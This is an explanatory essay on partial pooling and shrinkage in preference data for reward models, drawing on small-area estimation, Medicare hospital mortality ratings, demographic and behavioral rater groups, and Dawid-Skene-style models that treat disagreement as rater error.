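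Gelman recommends a prior that treats all values of τ as equally likely, or one that mildly favors smaller values when there are few groups. With only one or two groups, the equal-likelihood prior leads to an infinite τ and no shrinkage. He finds it awkward that the prior fixes this in advance, "with the data having no say in the matter". For Ana and Ben, this prior would leave the estimates at 75 and 60, whereas the subtraction method brought them to 68 and 67. Both are standard ways of learning τ from the data, but on the same eight ratings, using this prior amounts to presuming that people differ, while using the subtraction method is close to presuming that they agree.

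The problem shrinks as the number of people grows, since each additional person is evidence about how much people differ. But even a pipeline with a thousand raters needs the right τ for the question at hand. People may agree about which of two answers has better grammar and disagree strongly about blunt correction. A single estimate of τ² over all questions would then be too high for grammar and too low for blunt correction. A separate estimate for each question would often rest on a handful of raters, such as the four who judged each pair in MultiPref. The estimate also includes every persistent difference between people, whatever its cause. If Ben always reads "bluntly" as "rudely", his misreading adds to τ² just as a difference in values would.

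Even with a perfect estimate of τ, someone still has to choose the shrinkage target, and Stein's guarantee doesn't help because it holds for any target. The choice matters most for people with few answers, whose estimates depend mostly on the target. A wrong target can pull the estimates for a whole group away from its members' actual views. For someone who has given no answers, the estimate is the target itself, but partial pooling adds a measure of uncertainty. It gives 70 with a standard deviation of 10 points, while complete pooling gives 70 with no allowance for the person being different. A pipeline that stores only the 70 loses this advantage.

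### A test on 1,394 raters

*PEBS* (Raj, 2026) applied partial pooling to the reward models used in RLHF. The name stands for per-rater empirical-Bayes shrinkage, where "empirical Bayes" means estimating τ and the shared mean from the same data. Raj used PRISM, a public dataset in which 1,500 people from 75 countries talked with several chatbots and scored the replies from 0 to 100. Each participant has a stable ID, so researchers can see which scores came from the same person.

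Raj first trained an ordinary reward model on everyone's preferences. The next step was to predict each person's scores from the model's:

score = slope × reward + baseline + noise

A person's baseline is how high they score in general, and their slope is how many points they add when the reward goes up by one. Raj estimated both for each of 1,394 people with at least six ratings, then pulled each estimate toward the population's value using the weight derived above. The standard deviation was about 11 points for baselines across people and about 23.5 for the noise, so the values of 10 and 25 in the running example are realistic for scores of this kind.

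Raj then predicted ratings that had been left out of the fitting. With one slope and baseline for everyone, the typical error (root mean squared error) was 25.52 points. Separate values for each person reduced it to 23.73, and partial pooling reduced it to 23.33, which is 8.58% lower than with the shared values. Most of this improvement came from letting people differ at all, since partial pooling was only 0.4 points better than separate estimates. These people had each given between 6 and 144 ratings. Partial pooling mattered more for people with fewer ratings. It beat the shared values once a person had five ratings, while separate estimates needed about twenty. With around three ratings, partial pooling did slightly worse than the shared values.

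With so many raters, the choice of τ made almost no difference. Raj simulated data like PRISM's and found that having to estimate τ increased the expected squared error by only about 0.2%. In this setting, the lecture notes' advice is sound.

As Stein's theorem would suggest, not everyone benefited, and predictions for 392 people (28.1%) were worse than with the shared values. Raj warns that the method pulls people with few ratings most strongly toward the shared values, and that if these people come disproportionately from underrepresented populations, the method will disadvantage those populations. Raj recommends auditing minority raters separately when rare, extreme views matter to a decision.

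Partial pooling did not change the predictions of which answer a person would prefer. Both it and the shared values picked the right answer in 68.34% of pairs. Raj proves that these predictions cannot change when slopes are positive, because multiplying two rewards by the same positive number and adding the same baseline changes the scores but not their order. If the shared reward model ranks a long answer above a short one, partial pooling will too for every rater with a positive slope, even one who always prefers short answers. Only a negative slope could reverse the order, and only one of the 1,394 people had one, barely below zero.

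So we can learn a lot from this result about how people use the scale but little about what they want. Correcting the baselines alone reduced the error by 7.46%, out of a total reduction of 8.58%. Raj found this part of the gain again after scrambling the rewards, so it would have appeared even if the reward model had learned nothing. It mostly reflects that some people give higher scores than others. The slopes account for the rest, and they are harder to interpret. Raj attributes most of their variation to differences in values, because it is much larger than noise would produce. But someone who habitually uses the whole scale would also have a consistently steep slope.

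Raj predicted preferences more accurately by using the corrected rewards to relabel the training pairs and then training a new model with DPO. For people whose data was not used in training, accuracy rose by 12.9 percentage points with one base model and by 8.8 with another, though the second figure comes from a single run. It is unclear how much of this gain came from partial pooling, since the correction does not change how each rater ranks any two answers.

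Results on other datasets were mixed. On PluriHarms, in which 100 people rated how harmful 150 prompts were, correcting both the baselines and the slopes reduced the error by 9.66%, but correcting only one of them made predictions worse. On MultiPref, the gain was only 0.47%, although a formula that had accurately forecast the gain on four other datasets predicted 18%. Raj explains that responses on MultiPref's five-level scale do not follow the bell curve that the method assumes. This failure matters because most preference data looks more like MultiPref than like PRISM's 0-to-100 scores.

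The largest failures were on HelpSteer2, where the error for one of the scores more than doubled when Raj built the reward model from Llama-3-8B or Yi-1.5-34B. These failures are not evidence about differences between people, because HelpSteer2's public release does not identify its raters. Raj instead treated its five scoring attributes, such as coherence and verbosity, as if they were five raters.

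### Partial pooling inside the reward model

A pipeline that is supposed to learn different preferences has to let people differ in how they rank answers. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *PAL*, do this by building the shared and individual parts into the reward model itself. Their model learns a small number K of prototypes, each a typical pattern of preferences, and treats every user as a mixture of them. In one version, the reward that user i gives to an answer is

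rᵢ = f(answer) · [aᵢ₁g₁(prompt) + … + aᵢₖgₖ(prompt)]

Here f turns the answer into a list of numbers that describe it, and each g turns the prompt into a list of what one prototype rewards. The dot multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds the results, so a good match gets a high reward. The weights aᵢ are positive or zero and add up to 1.

The model learns f and the prototypes from everyone's comparisons, and only the K weights from the individual user's, so it needs few comparisons per person. For a new user with no comparisons, Chen and colleagues suggest using the average of all existing users' weights, just as the partial pooling formula falls back on the shared mean. If K is 1, everyone has the same reward, which is complete pooling. More prototypes let people differ more, so K partly serves the same purpose as τ, and the builder chooses it by checking which value best predicts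 new comparisons.

In a test on pairs of summaries of Reddit posts, PAL correctly predicted 92.8% of users' choices, compared with 58.9% for a single model trained with DPO for all users. For users who were not in the training data, PAL reached 91.6% after ten comparisons from each. An earlier personalized method correctly predicted about 55% of new users' choices, no better than the single model.

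These figures show that the method can recover hidden groups, but not that real people fall into such groups. The preferences were generated by a rule under which one group always favored the longer summary and a smaller group always favored the shorter one. A model with two prototypes fits that population exactly. On Pick-a-Pic, a dataset of people's actual choices between generated images, PAL was only about 2% more accurate than a leading single-reward model trained on the same version of the data. The preferences in Pick-a-Pic may be less varied than those in the constructed example, or harder to summarize with a few prototypes.

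PAL also limits how much users' estimated views can differ. It models every user as a mixture of prototypes, so it cannot represent a view more extreme than all of them. In a ratings version of the running example, prototypes at 60 and 80 could never represent someone at 40, even after a thousand answers. The simple formula does not have this problem, because w approaches 1 as answers accumulate, and the estimate approaches the person's own average.

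Other learned models can have a similar limit for a different reason. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* examines a one-layer version of the network behind most language models, which reads a new person's comparisons and predicts their next choice. The researchers prove that, for some populations, the network will keep predicting some people's choices wrongly, even with unlimited comparisons from them and unlimited training data. The network averages a person's choices and interprets the average in the single way that worked best for the people it was trained on, which cannot be right for everyone. Builders therefore cannot assume that a default will disappear once a person has given enough answers, although the proof covers only this simple network and the researchers avoid the problem by also recording how long people take to choose.

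## Which average to pull an estimate toward: lessons from small-area statistics

Someone who has given few answers gets an estimate close to the shrinkage target. In the running example the target is the population mean, but a builder could instead use the mean of a smaller group the person belongs to. Government statisticians have faced this choice for decades, because they often have to publish figures for places where they have interviewed very few people.

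Statisticians call the problem of making estimates for groups with little data small-area estimation. Pfeffermann (2013), in *New Important Developments in Small Area Estimation*, notes that the name is confusing, because the difficulty comes from the size of the sample, not the area. The "areas" can also be industries or sociodemographic groups, and the same mathematics works if each is a single rater. Governments use these estimates to allocate funds and plan health and education programs, so they need a good estimate for every area, not just a good average.

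### Direct, synthetic and composite estimates

Suppose a statistician wants to know the average income in a town and has survey responses from twelve of its residents. The direct estimate is the average of those twelve. It has no systematic error if the survey chose people at random, but it is noisy. Its variance is

(S²/n) × (1 − n/N)

where S² is the variance of incomes within the town, n is the number of people in the sample and N is the number who live there. The second factor matters only if the survey reached a large share of the town.

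To make a synthetic estimate, the statistician fits one regression to the responses from all towns, predicting income from facts already on record about each town, such as tax returns and house prices. The estimate for town i is xᵢ·β, where xᵢ is the facts about that town and β is the regression's coefficients, which are the same for every town. This estimate has little noise because β is fitted to thousands of responses. But if a town doesn't follow the general pattern, perhaps because retired people with low incomes own its expensive houses, its estimate can be badly biased.

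If the statistician knows nothing about the towns, the synthetic estimate for every town is the overall mean. This is complete pooling. A standard reward model also pools completely, so it in effect makes a synthetic estimate for every rater without using any facts about them. The direct estimate corresponds to no pooling.

A composite estimate is a weighted average of the direct and synthetic estimates. The best weight for a town depends on how biased the synthetic estimate is there. Pfeffermann says this bias is usually impossible to assess accurately. Many statisticians therefore just give the direct estimate more weight when the sample is larger.

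Robert Fay and Roger Herriot of the US Census Bureau published a more principled solution in 1979. They wanted to estimate income per person in places with fewer than 1,000 people, for a program that shared federal revenue with local governments. Their model has two parts:

yᵢ = θᵢ + eᵢ

θᵢ = xᵢ·β + vᵢ

Here yᵢ is the direct estimate, θᵢ is the true average and eᵢ is the sampling error, whose variance Dᵢ the statistician treats as known. The last term, vᵢ, is how far the town departs from what its characteristics predict. Nobody knows vᵢ for a single town, but the model treats these departures as random draws with a common variance A, which the statistician can estimate from all the towns together. The resulting estimate is

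wᵢ × yᵢ + (1 − wᵢ) × xᵢ·β, where wᵢ = A / (A + Dᵢ)

This is the partial-pooling formula with a regression in place of the overall mean. The variance A replaces the between-person variance τ², and it is smaller because it includes only the differences the regression doesn't explain. If the characteristics explain a share R² of the differences between towns, A is (1 − R²)τ². For a town with no responses, A is the expected squared error, so characteristics that explain 20% of the differences reduce that error by 20%. For a town with many responses, they reduce the error by almost nothing.

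Fay and Herriot found that their estimates had a lower average error than either the direct estimates or county averages. They also kept each estimate within one standard error of the direct one, a version of the cap that Efron and Morris proposed for players like Clemente. Datta and Ghosh (2012), in *Small Area Shrinkage Estimation*, call shrinkage toward a regression estimate the key to the field. But Pfeffermann warns that even the most elaborate model helps little unless the characteristics it uses predict well.

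The same method could work for raters. In the running example, suppose a tenth of all raters belong to one community, and half of its members hold the minority view of blunt correction. The community's mean is then about 57, halfway between the two views, and membership explains about 20% of the between-person variance. A member who has given no answers gets an estimate of 57 instead of 70. After one rating of 40, the estimate is 55 instead of 66.

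The new target reduces the average squared error for silent members of the community by about 40%. The error falls from 30 points to 17 for those who hold the minority view, but rises from 3 points to 17 for those who agree with the wider population.

### Estimates that vary less than the truth

Even with a good target, composite estimates are too similar to one another, a problem statisticians call over-shrinkage. If people's true positions have variance τ², their own averages have variance τ²/w, because noise adds to the spread. Multiplying each average's distance from the mean by w gives estimates with variance wτ², which is less than τ² whenever w is below 1. In the running example, with six answers from each person, the standard deviation is 10 points for the true positions, about 14 for people's own averages, and about 7 for the composite estimates.

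This matters to a builder who wants to know how many people hold an unusual view. The table shows what share of people the builder would place below 50 or above 85 on blunt correction, if everyone gives six answers and the target is the overall mean:

| Positions used for the count | Below 50 | Above 85 |
|---|---|---|
| True positions | 10% | 0% |
| People's own averages | 9% | 11% |
| Partial pooling | 1% | under 1% |
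| Constrained Bayes | 6% | 3% |

When each person's view is estimated from their own average alone, a large group appears to hold an extreme view that nobody holds. Partial pooling removes this false group and gives the most accurate estimates of individual views, but it also hides most of the real minority.

Constrained Bayes, which Thomas Louis proposed in 1984 and Malay Ghosh later generalized, stretches the estimates away from their mean until they vary as much as the true positions should. When everyone has given the same number of answers, this means replacing the weight w with its square root, here 0.70 instead of 0.49. Someone whose answers average 40 then gets an estimate of 49 instead of 55. The typical error rises only from 7.1 points to 7.7. The estimates still undercount the minority because the true positions form two clusters, and stretching corrects the spread of the estimates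 but not the shape of their distribution. A builder may therefore need one set of estimates for predicting what each person wants and another for describing the population.

The composite estimates for a state's towns may also imply a different average income from the state survey's figure, even when the survey is large enough to measure that average well. Benchmarking adjusts the town estimates to match the reliable figure, most simply by multiplying them all by the same number. If the towns imply an average of $29,000 and the state survey shows $30,000, the statistician multiplies every town's estimate by 30/29. This corrects a regression that is too low everywhere, but not one that is too low for small towns and too high for large ones, because those errors can cancel in the total. Correcting them requires a reliable figure for small towns as a group.

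### Small hospitals and the national average

Medicare, the US public health insurance program for older people, made this kind of error on Hospital Compare, a website where patients could look up hospitals' death rates for heart-attack patients. Nationally, about 15% of heart-attack patients who reach a hospital alive die within 30 days. Some small hospitals treat only a few such patients a year, so their raw death rates fluctuate widely.

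Medicare stabilized the rates with partial pooling. George, Ročková and colleagues (2017), in *Mortality Rate Estimation and Standardization for Public Reporting*, write its model as

log(p / (1 − p)) = αₕ + x·β

where p is a patient's chance of dying within 30 days, x lists risk factors such as age and earlier heart attacks, and αₕ is the effect of hospital h. The model assumes that the hospital effects follow a bell curve around a single national mean. A hospital with three heart-attack patients therefore gets an effect close to that mean, almost regardless of what happened to them.

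George and colleagues asked whether this average risk at small hospitals was "a discovery or an assumption", and answered that "it is a mistake". Many earlier studies had found higher death rates at hospitals that treat few heart attacks, even after allowing for how ill the patients were. Silber, Rosenbaum and colleagues (2010) had also shown, using data on 208,157 patients at 3,629 hospitals, that Medicare's model underestimated deaths at small hospitals and that adding the number of patients improved its predictions.

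George and colleagues analyzed 377,615 cases at 4,289 hospitals from July 2009 to December 2011. They fitted their models to the first two years and kept the last six months for testing. In their simplest alternative to Medicare's model, the target depends on a hospital's volume, meaning its number of Medicare heart-attack patients over three years:

target for hospital h = γ₀ + γ₁ × log(volumeₕ + 1)

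If γ₁ is zero, every hospital has the same target, the national mean, and the model is the same as Medicare's. The data could have supported that result, but the estimate of γ₁ was −0.106, with a 95% interval from −0.116 to −0.096. At that value, the odds of death fall by about 7% each time volume doubles, and are about 38% lower at a hospital with 1,000 patients than at one with 10.

A hospital with three patients provides too little data to check its own prediction, but hundreds of small hospitals together provide plenty. George and colleagues took the fifth of hospitals with the lowest volume, which had each treated at most 23 Medicare heart-attack patients in three years. These hospitals treated 1,302 such patients in the six months kept for testing. The researchers matched each of them with five similar patients at the fifth of hospitals with the highest volume. Without matching, the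 comparison would have been unfair, since the patients at small hospitals were 84 years old on average, compared with 78 at large ones, and more of them had dementia or a history of pneumonia. The researchers then averaged each model's individual predictions and compared the results with the actual death rates:

| | Small hospitals | Similar patients at large hospitals |
|---|---|---|
| Actual death rate | 28.3% | 19.8% |
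| Medicare's model | 23.1% | 21.6% |
| Model with volume | 28.4% | 20.7% |

Medicare's model predicted a gap in death rates of 1.5 percentage points between small and large hospitals, but the actual gap was 8.5 points. About 68 more patients died at the small hospitals than the model predicted. A fuller model, which included nurses per bed and other traits, predicted individual outcomes best overall, but its estimate of the death rate at small hospitals, 29.6%, was slightly too high.

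The choice of target also changed the ratings patients would read. George and colleagues classed a hospital as average unless its 95% interval lay entirely above or below the national rate. Medicare's model classed all 1,116 hospitals in the lowest-volume quarter as average, while the fuller model classed 906 of them as above average.

The problem would not have been visible in national figures. Medicare's model predicted a death rate of 12.7% for all patients at the highest-volume hospitals, close to the actual 12.4%. These hospitals treat so many of the patients that errors at the smallest hospitals barely affect the national total, so benchmarking to that total would not have corrected those errors.

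The partial-pooling formula uses sample size only to set how strongly an estimate is pulled toward the target. In Medicare's data, a small sample was also evidence that the hospital's true death rate was high. The same could happen with raters: if a task offends some people and they quit early, those who leave few answers will differ from those who stay, and partial pooling will pull their estimates toward the views of those who stayed. A builder can look for this by running the same check on raters with few answers.

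George and colleagues also argue that shrinkage helps noisy estimates only if the targets are appropriate. They criticize the common belief that shrinkage can do no harm, which they trace to Stein's paradox. Stein's result guarantees a lower total error, but the estimates for a particular group, such as small hospitals, can still get worse.

"The national mean" can refer to two different numbers. George and colleagues point out that the average hospital is riskier than the hospital that treats the average patient, because there are many small hospitals but most patients go to larger ones. A feedback pipeline can likewise estimate either the average person's view or the average answer. Standard reward-model training gives every comparison equal weight, so a rater who contributes a thousand comparisons influences the shared estimate a hundred times as much as one who contributes ten.

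### Reasons to leave hospital traits out

Medicare had reasons for using a single target. In 2011 the agency that runs it asked a committee of statisticians for advice, and the committee responded with a white paper, *Statistical Issues in Assessing Hospital Performance* (Ash, Fienberg and colleagues, 2012). They agreed that raw rates were unusable for the smallest hospitals. A hospital with two heart-attack patients can only have a raw death rate of 0%, 50% or 100%, while its true rate is almost certainly between 5% and 25%. The dispute was over whether hospital traits such as volume should affect the target.

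One objection to a target based on volume is that it is unfair to good small hospitals. A small hospital with excellent care has too few patients for its own record to outweigh the poor record of other small hospitals, so the target makes it look worse than it is. George and colleagues concede this and suggest publishing the uncertainty around each estimate and looking for other traits that distinguish good small hospitals from bad ones. Ash and colleagues also favor adding such traits. But a national target is also unfair, because it makes bad small hospitals look safer than they are, and their patients bear the risk.

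Volume may also partly result from quality, since patients avoid hospitals with bad reputations. Ash and colleagues therefore preferred traits such as the number of beds, or volume from earlier years. George and colleagues later tested hospitals' 2008 bed counts, which predated their data, and still found a strong association with death rates. The objection matters less when the aim is prediction, because low volume caused by poor care is still evidence of poor care.

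A more serious concern is that small hospitals may treat patients who are sicker in ways the records don't show. A high death rate would then reflect the patients and not the care. George and colleagues acknowledge that the matched comparison can't rule this out, because it matched patients only on recorded traits. A builder who compares groups of raters has a similar problem. If one community rates blunt correction lower, its members may object to bluntness, or they may have read a poor translation of the question. Pulling estimates toward the community's mean will improve predictions of its members' answers in either case, but it will improve estimates of what they value only if they object to bluntness.

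Some people also worried that using hospital traits would hold small hospitals to a lower standard. Ash and colleagues answered this by separating two parts of the calculation. Medicare judges a hospital by the ratio

deaths at this hospital / deaths expected nationally for the same kinds of patients

The denominator of the ratio must not include hospital traits, because otherwise Medicare would be comparing small hospitals only with one another. But the numerator estimates what happens at the individual hospital, and traits can make that estimate more accurate. The committee saw a strong case for using traits such as the number of beds in the numerator. It neither endorsed nor rejected using volume, and called for more study. It also suggested that Medicare consider publishing histogram estimates, which correct over-shrinkage by giving the set of rates the right spread and shape.

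The builder of a feedback pipeline can likewise use community membership to guess what a member who gave no feedback thinks, and still judge the finished assistant by whether it serves that community as well as it serves any other.

The right average to pull toward also depends on what the estimate is for. Ash and colleagues distinguish Medicare's task of rating hospitals from a patient's choice of hospital, for which they would include every relevant hospital trait. Value learning is closer to the patient's choice, because its purpose is to estimate what a person wants as accurately as possible, not to grade that person.

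### A demographic group as the target

Demographic traits are the most obvious basis for a target among the things a builder might know about a rater in advance. They clearly matter for some questions. *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues, 2023) analyzes safety ratings from 252 people in the US and India, now known as the DICES dataset. The raters judged 1,340 conversations in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into saying something unsafe. In one, the user suggests looking for "the lynching tree" and the chatbot replies cheerfully. Of the 23 Black raters who judged it, 70% called it unsafe, compared with 36% of the 25 White raters.

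Differences this large on one conversation may not persist across all of them. Homan and colleagues fitted multilevel models with a partially pooled effect for each rater and each conversation, then added demographic terms. Ratings did not clearly vary by race alone. For gender alone, the estimated probability of a difference was 89%, but the probability of a large one was only 38%. Combinations of traits mattered more. East Asian women were about 54% less likely than White men to rate a conversation unsafe, while South Asian women were more likely than White raters of either gender to report a problem. Age also mattered, but the paper is inconsistent about the direction of the effect.

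These combinations did little to explain the ratings overall. The effects of individual raters and conversations alone accounted for 59% of the variance. Adding demographic traits and the phase of data collection raised this to 60%, and allowing the traits to interact didn't raise it further. A rater's individual effect already includes whatever their background contributes, so this doesn't show that the traits are irrelevant. It suggests that knowing someone's demographics adds little once a model has many of their ratings.

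Finer groups also bring back the small-area problem of having too few people in each group. The dataset's eight racial categories, two main genders, three age groups and two main levels of education make 96 combinations for 252 people. Only ten raters were Indigenous. The category "Other" contained seven people: four who were Middle Eastern or North African, two who preferred not to state their race and one who chose "Other". The model estimated that this group was 2.6 times more likely than White raters to give an answer other than "safe", with a 96% chance that the difference was real. A builder who used the group's average as a target would pull the estimate for the next person who declined to state their race toward the average of these seven people.

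Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues (2023), in *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation*, tested whether demographic groups help predict individuals' judgments. The ecological fallacy is the mistake of assuming that what is true of a group on average is true of each member. The researchers used 111,780 judgments by 5,002 Americans of whether online comments were toxic. Their basic model had a shared language model and a separate output layer for each person. They then added layers shared by people of the same gender, age group, education or sexual orientation. As a control, they shuffled people randomly among the groups.

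The real groups did not significantly improve on either the basic model or the random groups. Among women, for example, the accuracy score (out of 100) was 62.23 without groups, 62.25 with real gender groups and 62.41 with random ones.

This study used a small language model by today's standards, but later work has had similar results. *Beyond Demographics* (2025) found that models usually predicted raters' answers better when given an identifier for each rater, which let them learn that person's habits, than when given the raters' demographic traits. *Demographic Prompting at Scale* (2026) reports that telling a language model more of a rater's traits can reduce its agreement with that rater.

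However, the 2023 experiment is weak evidence about people with few judgments, for whom the target matters most. Everyone in it had provided at least 20, and the average was about 22. With the variances of the running example, 22 answers would get a weight of 0.78, leaving 0.22 for the target. Orlikowski and colleagues note that group traits can help as base rates for predicting individuals. They also expect groups to be more useful when the content concerns those groups, as in the lynching conversation, than for toxicity in general.

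The partial-pooling study of PRISM gives a more direct estimate of how good a target based on demographics would be. Raj tested whether age, gender, region, education, political orientation or fluency in English predicted people's baselines and slopes. After correction for multiple tests, only the effect of gender on the baseline remained significant, and it explained just 1.8% of the variance. By the Fay-Herriot formula, using a separate target for each gender would reduce the expected squared error in the baseline of someone with no ratings by about 1.8%. The standard deviation of the baselines around their target would fall from 10.8 points to 10.7.

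With 1,394 people, the tests would probably have detected any single trait that explained more than a few percent of the variation in baselines. But baselines mostly reflect how people use the scale, so men and women could have similar baselines and still prefer different answers, a difference this analysis would not show. The result is good evidence against using these traits to correct scores, but much weaker evidence against using them to predict what people want.

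### People who answer alike as the target

A builder can also group raters by their answers alone. Belay, Ahmad and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Majority Voting*, did this for 40 datasets in 18 languages, covering sentiment, emotion and hate speech. They measured how often each pair of raters agreed on the items both had labeled, usually with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement. They then used a standard clustering algorithm to group raters who tended to agree. In a Nigerian Pidgin dataset, for example, eleven raters formed clusters of three, three and five.

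The researchers then gave each item one label per cluster, usually by majority vote within the cluster, and trained models to predict these labels. Their best methods predicted the final labels more accurately than a model trained on the overall majority vote or one that treated every rater separately. This looks like the usual advantage of partial pooling over both extremes, although the method pools people completely within each cluster.

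But the final labels were themselves majority votes, so the improvement shows that clusters help predict the majority's view, not that the models represent minorities better. The researchers also chose the number of clusters for practical reasons. They set it to the smallest number of labels that any item had, often three, and preferred odd numbers to avoid ties. If a dataset had five distinct points of view, this rule could force them into three clusters.

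Raj's comparison with another method, P-GenRM, is more relevant to individual raters. P-GenRM groups users into prototypes learned from data, much as PAL does. When Raj held out whole conversations and predicted their ratings, partial pooling toward everyone's average reduced the error by 5.88%, while P-GenRM reduced it by 8.13%. This suggests that pulling estimates toward people with similar answers works better than pulling them toward everyone, at least when the builder already has some ratings from each person. The methods differ in other ways too, so the choice of target may not explain the whole gap.

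Demographic traits can help estimate the views of someone who has never answered, but behavioral groups can't. In the running example, suppose the builder uses both the two clusters of views and the community that is split between them. Before any answers, the estimate is 57 for a member of that community and 70 for someone whose background is unknown. After one rating of 40, the estimates are 50 and 66. After six ratings that average 40, they are 40 and 41, so knowing about the community hardly matters by then. A sensible pipeline would start from the background traits that predict answers to the question and quickly let the person's own answers outweigh them.

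The resulting groups may not reflect shared values. Raters who all read "bluntly" as "rudely" will agree with one another and end up in the same cluster, as will raters who always click the first option on an unshuffled form. Pulling a new rater's estimate toward such a cluster's average may predict their next answer very well but misrepresent what they want.

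## Models that treat disagreement as rater error

A partial-pooling model treats an unusual answer as part noise and part real difference in view, while an older family of models treats it as noise alone. These older models assume that every item has one true label, so they count any other label as the rater's error. Unlike a majority vote, they keep track of who gave which answer, but only to estimate how reliable each rater is.

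### Estimating the truth and the raters together

The best-known of these models comes from medicine. Several anesthetists read standard forms about 45 patients and rated each patient's health before surgery on a four-point scale. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate each doctor's error rates without knowing the correct ratings. *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* (2024), an overview of the field, calls the move from majority voting to such models a milestone.

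The Dawid-Skene model has an error table for each rater. The entry θⱼ(k, l) is the chance that rater j answers l when the true label is k. Anyone who knew these tables could work out how likely each label is for a given item. Pullin, Gurrin and Vukcevic (2023), in *Statistical Models for Repeated Categorical Ratings*, give the formula, which in simpler notation is

P(true label of item i is k) = πₖ × Πⱼ θⱼ(k, yᵢⱼ) / (the same product, summed over all labels)

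Here πₖ is the share of items whose true label is k, yᵢⱼ is rater j's answer on item i, and Πⱼ is the product over all raters.

Conversely, anyone who knew the true labels could fill in the tables by counting. In practice nobody knows the labels or the tables, so the method alternates between estimating each. It starts by guessing the labels, usually from the share of votes each one received. It then estimates each rater's table by counting how often they gave each answer to items with each label. (An item that is 80% likely to be "healthy" counts as 0.8 of a healthy item.) It uses these tables to recalculate the label probabilities and repeats both steps until the numbers stop changing. This is the expectation-maximization (EM) algorithm, which Dawid and Skene's abstract describes as "slow but sure".

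EM often estimates that some error has a probability of exactly zero. If a rater's table implies that they never call a sick patient healthy, a single "healthy" from that rater outweighs any number of "sick" answers from others. To avoid this, Pullin and colleagues start each row of the table with the equivalent of about eight imaginary ratings, 60% of them correct. This also builds in a mild presumption that raters are usually right. The model needs an assumption like this because it would fit the data equally well if every label and every rater's table were reversed.

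Multiplying the raters' probabilities together is valid only if their errors are independent given the true label. *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019) calls this the model's key assumption. It is reasonable when doctors make mistakes because they are tired, but not when raters share an outlook.

*Learning Whom to Trust with MACE* (Hovy, Berg-Kirkpatrick and colleagues, 2013) replaced the error table with a simpler account of how errors arise. On each item, a rater either pays attention and gives the true label or "spams", picking an answer out of habit regardless of the item, such as always clicking the first option. The model estimates how often each rater pays attention and which answers each one tends to give when spamming. It attributes every wrong answer to spamming, although the researchers knew that attentive people also make mistakes. They wanted a model with few enough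 parameters to learn from data of unknown quality.

Both models estimate each rater's reliability from that rater's answers alone, which works poorly for people who have given few. In *Comparing Bayesian Models of Annotation*, Paun, Carpenter and colleagues (2018) tested them against versions with partial pooling, including one that pulls each rater's error table toward the average table. The partial pooling applies only to raters' accuracy. All six models in the comparison give each item one true label, so they pool people's views completely.

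### Where there is a fact to find

These models work well when the question has a right answer. The comparison by Paun and colleagues used four datasets for which experts had supplied the answers. In one, 164 people judged whether one sentence follows from another, with ten answers per item. Another came from an online game in which 294 players labeled how phrases in a text refer to things, for example whether a phrase introduces something new. Half of the players gave 13 labels or fewer. The table shows how often each method recovered the experts' answer:

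| Method | Does one sentence follow from another? | Phrase game |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 90% | 88% |
| One error table for all raters | 89% | 87% |
| Dawid-Skene | 92% | 94% |
| MACE | 93% | 93% |
| Dawid-Skene with partial pooling | 93% | 89% |

On the other two datasets the methods were about equally accurate, mostly because nearly all the raters were good.

Partial pooling did badly on the game. Paun and colleagues think this was because the players fell into two groups, a handful of skilled ones who did most of the work and many weaker ones. The model assumed a single population, so it pulled the skilled players' tables toward an average that described neither group. A bell curve had the same problem with the two clusters of views on blunt correction. Paun and colleagues suggest a prior with more than one peak.

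The game data also include seven players who admitted to spamming. They answered "new" almost every time, which is often correct, so their median accuracy was 55%. In a model with an error table, a player who always answers "new" has no effect on the result, so nobody has to remove that player from the data. Each of the player's answers multiplies the probability of every label by the same number, which cancels out of the formula.

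Agreement with other raters is a much cruder test of a rater's quality than MACE. Hovy and colleagues point out that removing the rater who agrees least with the others always raises the average agreement, until only one rater is left. On three language tasks, raw agreement correlated with raters' true accuracy at between 0.73 and 0.81, while the better version of MACE reached 0.90 or 0.91.

Hovy and colleagues also simulated pools of 20 raters in which most answered carelessly. MACE could recover the right labels with fewer good raters than majority vote needed, because people who answer at random rarely agree with one another. If raters either report the truth or click at random, several who keep giving the same answers are probably reporting the truth. That inference is sound for a question like which of two events happened first, but on a question of value, people can also agree consistently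 because they share a view. If two groups consistently answer from different views, the model generally treats the larger group's view as the truth.

### How a careful minority loses its vote

Some builders now apply this approach to preferences. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) notes that raters often disagree, "especially for controversial or subjective topics". Its method assumes that each comparison has one unobserved true preference. It alternates between estimating this preference and estimating each rater's reliability, much as Dawid and Skene did, and uses the results to weight the training data. A pipeline can therefore record who gave each answer and still presume agreement.

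Suppose raters mark an assistant's replies as acceptable or unacceptable. The majority finds half of all replies acceptable. A minority rejects some of these, the 30% of all replies that are correct but blunt, and agrees with the majority about the other 70%. Majority raters mistakenly mark 5% of replies contrary to their own judgment, and minority raters never do.

The simplest version of the Dawid-Skene model gives each rater a single accuracy p instead of a table. *Error Rate Bounds and Iterative Weighted Majority Voting for Crowdsourcing* (2014) notes that researchers call this the one-coin model. When both labels are equally common, the formula reduces to a weighted vote, in which each rater's vote counts for

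weight = ln(p / (1 − p))

*Consistency of weighted majority votes* (2013) credits Nitzan and Paroush with showing in 1982 that this is the best possible rule if there is one right answer, raters err independently and the accuracies are correct. But the model has to estimate accuracy from agreement with its own current labels, which are the majority's labels when there are enough majority raters. It therefore scores a majority rater as 95% accurate, with a weight of 2.94, and a minority rater as 70% accurate, with a weight of 0.85, even though the minority rater has never made a careless mistake.

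The low weight applies to every reply, including those the groups agree on. Suppose a reply gives false information, and anyone who read it carefully would reject it. Three minority raters reject it, and one majority rater accepts it by mistake. The three rejections have a combined weight of 2.54, less than the 2.94 for the single acceptance. The model therefore estimates a 60% chance that the reply is acceptable, whereas a simple majority vote would have rejected it.

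With the new weights, the minority also loses most of the disputed replies it would have won by luck. If the minority is a fifth of the pool and five people judge each reply, its members outnumber the majority on about 6% of replies, so its view would prevail on about 6% of the blunt replies under majority vote. Once the votes are weighted, three minority votes no longer beat two majority votes. The minority needs at least four of the five raters, which happens less than 1% of the time. (These figures ignore slips.) Each round of estimation therefore makes the labels more uniform, which makes the minority look less accurate in the next round.

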